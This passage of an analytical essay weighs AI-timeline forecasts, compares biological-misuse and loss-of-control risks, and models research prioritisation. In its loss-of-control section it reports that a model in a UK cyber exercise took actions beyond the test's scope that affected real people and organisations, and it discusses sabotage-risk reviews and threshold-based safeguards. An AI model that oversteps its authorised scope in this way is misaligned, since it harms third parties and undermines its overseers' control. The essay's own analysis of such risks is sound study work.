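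A longer wait also changes which projects are worth doing. By 2035, different companies might lead, AI might be built with new methods, and export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Mass unemployment could make voters much more willing to restrict AI. Ord therefore recommends that people preparing for late arrival rely less on the companies and politicians who have power now, and avoid compromising their principles to win favour. Greenblatt sees the same unpredictability as a reason to prepare for early arrival, which involves less guesswork.

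#### Problems with no plan for an early date

Michael Dickens disputes Ord's claim that specialists already hedge strongly against early arrival. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens 2025) discusses the problems that would remain even if people could align AI, such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. People usually respond to these problems by proposing more research. In a comment on Ord's essay, Dickens said he had seen almost no research reports on them that addressed how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon. The best answer he knew of was to pause AI development, and he thought too few people worked on gaining time.

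This exposes a gap in Forethought's advice. If everyone who wants to improve the future after a safe transition prepares for 2045, nobody will be ready in 2027. The gap is made worse because more people are expected to work on these problems later, which gives each person a reason to leave them for now.

A pause also differs from other work because it could delay AI's arrival. On Taylor's estimates, a delay from 2027 to 2035 would raise the value of a future without takeover from 0.21 to 0.27, in addition to any fall in the risk of takeover. But those estimates are for a world in which AI takes until 2035 for ordinary reasons, partly because progress is difficult. If governments paused AI when it was nearly ready, it might advance very fast once they lifted the pause. The extra years would still help people prepare, but they might not bring the slower progress that makes Taylor and MacAskill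 prefer a later date.

### Disagreements about the date and about what effort can achieve

In his comment, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gave transformative AI only a 20% chance within five years. Part of this gap comes from Ord's more demanding milestone, which also requires AI that could take over the world and that is at least doubling the pace of scientific progress.

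Even if the two forecasts concerned the same event, they would not explain much of the disagreement over long projects. The book would keep 80% of its value on Ord's probabilities and 50% on Greenblatt's. Someone who considered it twice as good as any quick project, before allowing for the date, would still find it at least as good on either forecast. Greenblatt also needs his claims about leverage to conclude that most people should focus on early arrival.

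Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, from a newsletter published by the funder Coefficient Giving, shows how much such claims can matter. It focuses on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI reaches some level of ability. Some of those decisions will come well after AI can automate research. The middle column below shows a rough division of their importance over time, which Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation with the post's author. To allow for leverage, the post then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three.

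| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The post applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. If we count only the importance of the decisions, the student gives up 15 points and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is worth taking. After the adjustment, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17, and should start work immediately instead.

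The decision changes once early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work done between 2029 and 2036. The post's factor of three is far above that, but it comes from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and the author says the figures may be "totally wrong". So a fairly small change in leverage can reverse a career decision even when everyone agrees about the dates.

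Forecasts of those dates have moved quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate its own research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI systems able to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but also that many sceptics remain.

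Anyone persuaded by these forecasts should give the 2027 scenario much more weight. If they think it twice as likely as the 2035 one, Forethought's threshold falls below 1, so preparing for 2027 can be better even if they would remove somewhat less risk there. But a higher probability of early arrival does not make a new organisation start faster or help a funder spend money well within a year. Whether early arrival would be merely dangerous or almost hopeless is a separate disagreement about the probability of takeover at a given date, which affects leverage through the S-shaped curve.

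Ord and Dickens also disagree about how much work already goes to each possible arrival date, which people could check. *Timelines to what?* suggests that the AI safety field's current division of effort may not be far from its adjusted figures, while Ord worries that the field is betting too heavily on early arrival. Delaney proposes measuring how the safety community divides its effort. Funders could then see which dates they are neglecting. The measurement would need to separate work on takeover from work on other problems, since Dickens could be right about the other problems even if Ord is right about the field as a whole.

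## Which AI risks are arriving first, and how far apart are they?

Whether to deal with a biological attack before loss of control depends partly on which danger arrives first and how long the gap is, so forecasts of when AI will transform the world alone can't settle it. If loss of control comes ten years after the attack, people can deal with the attack first and then turn to loss of control with more staff and better tools. If it comes one year after the attack and the work to prevent it takes three years, anyone who waits for the first danger to pass before starting will be too late.

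For planning, a danger arrives when it becomes possible, because safeguards have to be ready by then. As an invented example, suppose an attack is equally likely to become possible in any year from 2027 to 2031, and loss of control in any year from 2028 to 2037. On average, loss of control comes three and a half years later. But if the two dates are independent, loss of control has a 12% chance of coming first, and a 40% chance of coming either first or no more than two years after the attack.

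The real dates are linked, because fast progress in AI would bring both dangers forward. That link makes a reversed order less likely, but faster progress also shortens the gap. Two dangers that are four years apart at one pace of progress are two years apart at double that pace.

Loss of control can be the later risk and still be close, but the usual labels make the gap sound long. Researchers often call the harms of existing AI "near-term" and loss of control "long-term". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) argues that these terms have become misleading. As late as 2021, people tended to measure the time until the critical breakthrough in decades, but by 2024 many estimates were below ten years. He proposes dropping the terms, because it is confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen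 this decade. His objection is stronger now that some forecasters expect AI to replace whole research staffs in 2027.

### How near is biological misuse?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do difficult biology in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters turned off, while the other half had the internet but no AI.

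Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished. The researchers had designed the trial for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little and almost certainly did not transform what they could do.

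The trial doesn't show when that will change. Companies have since released much stronger models, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. The trial also left out trained biologists, though most of the biosecurity experts interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. In company tests from the same period, models generally helped experts work faster but often confused beginners.

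Anthropic uses one threshold for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave some of the reasons for its caution. He wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to use them for bioweapons.

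A threshold judgement gives a rough date for an ability, but an attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine each year, yet Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in recorded history. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether lack of knowledge has prevented more. If it has, attacks could follow soon after AI supplies the knowledge, but many years could pass if most people capable of an attack don't want to carry one out.

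The two thresholds also separate the survivable attack from the existential one. A known pathogen could kill a million people, but a pathogen able to end humanity would almost certainly have to be new. Experts told Transformer in early 2026 that they doubted even the best virologists could design one with the AI models then available. So the survivable attack has nearly arrived, but the existential attack, whose probability is a, may be no closer than loss of control.

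### How near is loss of control?

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems lacked the ability to cause a loss of control, which would also require propensity and opportunity. It also found that developers could no longer rule out their systems helping novices make biological weapons. This comparison supports the assumed order, in which biological misuse comes before loss of control, but it is ten months old.

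The evidence on ability since then comes mostly from the evaluator METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

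METR gave a similar reason a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the much weaker Claude Opus 4. Limited capability has therefore kept the risk low through a year of rapid progress. But it offers no protection against a model that is capable enough, and neither review shows how many generations away such a model is.

More direct evidence of propensity comes from an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. SiliconANGLE's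 *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of models interfering with the systems they work in, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

AI systems also have a growing opportunity to do harm. The same article describes an unreleased system, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily to write software and generate data for training other models. Such a system could do more harm than a chatbot if it pursued the wrong aims. None of this shows that the models aim to gain power, since a model that breaks rules to finish an exercise may have no further aim. But it suggests that ability is the main condition still missing, so the timing of loss of control depends heavily on how fast ability grows.

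#### The pace of progress

METR found in a study inside Anthropic that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

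Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. If he is right about automation, loss of control may be only a few years away. If progress also keeps accelerating to superintelligence, the gap between AI that greatly helps a bioterrorist and AI that people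 can't control could shrink to months.

### Thresholds as a rule of order

AI companies already have a way to order dangers without forecasting dates. Their safety frameworks describe levels of dangerous ability, and each company prepares safeguards against a danger as its models approach the relevant level. The danger whose threshold the models are closest to reaching gets attention first.

In outline, Anthropic tests new models for dangerous abilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy and compares the results with the policy's thresholds, including the two for weapons. Reaching the lower weapons threshold calls for safeguards such as classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges about biology. Another threshold concerns the automation of AI research, a step towards systems that people might lose control of. SiliconANGLE describes this threshold as a doubling of the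 pace of progress from before AI began speeding up the work. Every few months the company publishes a report on the risks from its models and what it is doing about them.

The rule works only if people can tell when a model has reached a threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not yet reached the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident than before. METR had access to much of the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

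Safeguards can also fail after a company has introduced them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its exchanges with contractors. Reaching a threshold also no longer necessarily stops development. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the latest version of the policy drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

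#### What happens if ability jumps

A rule based on thresholds assumes that ability rises gradually enough for people to see each threshold coming. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety makes this assumption explicit and calls it approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly smoothly. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI could speed up the research itself.

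So the rule can fail even if progress is smooth. Suppose safeguards against a danger take 12 months to build, and a company sets its warning level 12 months ahead of the danger at the current pace of progress. If the pace then doubles, the danger arrives six months after the warning, when the safeguards are half finished. To finish in time, the company would have to set the warning level earlier or start work before the warning.

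A real jump in capabilities would be a bigger problem for the rule of dealing with earlier risks first. The first test of a new model might show that it has already passed the threshold, leaving no time to prepare. One model might also cross the thresholds for novel weapons and for loss of control together, in which case the rule could not be used to decide which risk to deal with first.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities among the limitations of its analysis. Something like a jump has already happened in software security. According to SiliconANGLE, April's Mythos Preview was the first model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for novel weapons, but doubted that tests for that threshold would catch a step change in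 advance.

Capability thresholds are therefore most useful for safeguards that a company can add in weeks or months. They are a poor guide to when to start research on a problem that may take five years to solve, because a warning one year ahead would come four years too late.

### Less biological danger or more time for alignment

People can change the gap between these risks by speeding AI up or slowing it down. Some argue for speeding it up, because an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from engineered pandemics. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that this protection would come only at the end of a dangerous period that AI itself creates.

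The post's premise is that nobody yet knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. Without AI, people would probably learn how within a century. If AI compresses a century of science into ten years, they could know by 2036. This could happen even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons, because general biological knowledge would be enough. The post accepts that the total danger might be no greater than in a slower world, but it would come sooner and governments would have less time to respond.

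According to the post, the biological danger ends only when AI becomes powerful enough to suppress it, which would require AI to control nearly everything. Minimising biological risk therefore means making the dangerous period as short as possible. But people need that same period to learn how to align superintelligence, so shortening it increases the risk of an AI takeover.

How to make this trade depends on the size of each effect. Let h be the chance each year that an engineered pathogen ends humanity's future, and b, as before, the chance that loss of control does. Adding a year to the period is then worthwhile if

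**fall in b from the extra year > h × (1 − b), approximately**

With b at 20% and h at 0.5%, an extra year is worthwhile if it lowers b by more than 0.4 percentage points. With h at 5%, the threshold is about 4 points. Someone who wants to hurry towards superintelligence to reduce biological risk must therefore believe either that the yearly biological danger is very high or that another year of alignment research would achieve almost nothing.

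#### Using AI for defence

The main reply in the comments is that AI would also speed up defence. One commenter accused the post of assuming that AI speeds up biological research but none of the means of managing it. Attackers can use Mythos to find security flaws, but defenders with even a short lead can use it to find and repair the same flaws first.

Another commenter thought this works for software but may not work for biology. People can patch a program in days, but defending against engineered organisms might mean protecting whole ecosystems, and the commenter saw no general reason to expect defenders to win. The commenter also disputed the post's starting point, believing that some governments could already make a world-ending pathogen but don't want to.

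A third reply was that people have choices other than speeding up AI or slowing it down. They could collect data and train models specifically for defensive work, such as detecting outbreaks or watching for the early stages of an attack. The commenter accepted that better surveillance has its own dangers and that these measures would not give humanity unlimited time, but thought they could provide a lot of it.

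According to the post, arguments about defence don't matter here, because the chance of an extinction-level pathogen is currently close to zero and more knowledge can only raise it. This shows that AI could make the danger worse, but not by how much. Defence can help without reducing h to zero, because in the formula above, halving h halves the amount by which an extra year has to lower b. Better biological defences would therefore make it safer to take more time over alignment, provided that governments or companies took that time.

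David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the vast majority of measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. An obvious example is making companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, which American law did not require in early 2026.

### A comparison with numbers

Cotton-Barratt's direct model multiplies the ratios for probability, relevance and total work, and it shows how much the gap matters. The inputs below are invented, except the relevance ratio, which is the median from 2015.

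With a at 2% and b at 20%, eliminating the existential risk from the attack again gains about a twelfth as much as eliminating loss of control, so the first ratio is 0.082. Present work is 1.5 times as relevant to the attack as to loss of control. As in the earlier example, the attack is three years away and 500 researchers work on each danger, with both groups growing by 20% a year. But loss of control is now six years away instead of 15, so work on it will total about 5,000 researcher-years before it arrives, 2.7 times the 1,800 for the attack.

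**0.082 × 1.5 × 2.7 = 0.33**

An extra unit of work on loss of control is therefore worth about three times as much as one on the attack risk. With the original 15 years, the last ratio is 20 and the result rises to 2.4, so the next researcher should work on the attack risk.

Moving loss of control closer in time to the attack makes the attack less of a priority, though many people would expect the opposite. When both deadlines are close, both dangers are neglected, and the larger one should usually come first.

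Changing other inputs can also reverse the answer. Starting from the version with a six-year date, the table shows how much each input would have to change on its own to make the two kinds of work equally valuable.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Years until loss of control | 6 | About 10.6 |
| Chance that the attack is existential (a) | 2% | About 5.8% |
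| Chance of existential loss of control (b) | 20% | About 7.7% |
| Relevance of present work, attack ÷ loss of control | 1.5 | About 4.5 |
| Researcher-years on the attack by its date | 1,800 | About 600 |

The ratio for relevance is the least likely to change the answer, since none of the 2015 estimates was above 3, even for AI that was decades away. The two probabilities could easily change it. Someone who puts b below 5%, as in the post on misuse, should work on the attack even though the gap is short. Someone who thinks engineered pathogens could almost never be existential should put a far below 2%, which makes the case for loss of control much stronger.

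If a survivable attack made loss of control more likely, the case for preventing the attack would be stronger. With a 20% chance of such an attack and a 3-point rise in b, the result rises from 0.33 to about 0.45, which still favours prioritising loss of control.

In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, where work today mainly attracts more work later, the dates don't affect the result. If both dangers have received equal work so far, the result is 0.08 whether loss of control is six or 15 years away. The attack would take priority only if it had received less than about a twelfth as much work as loss of control.
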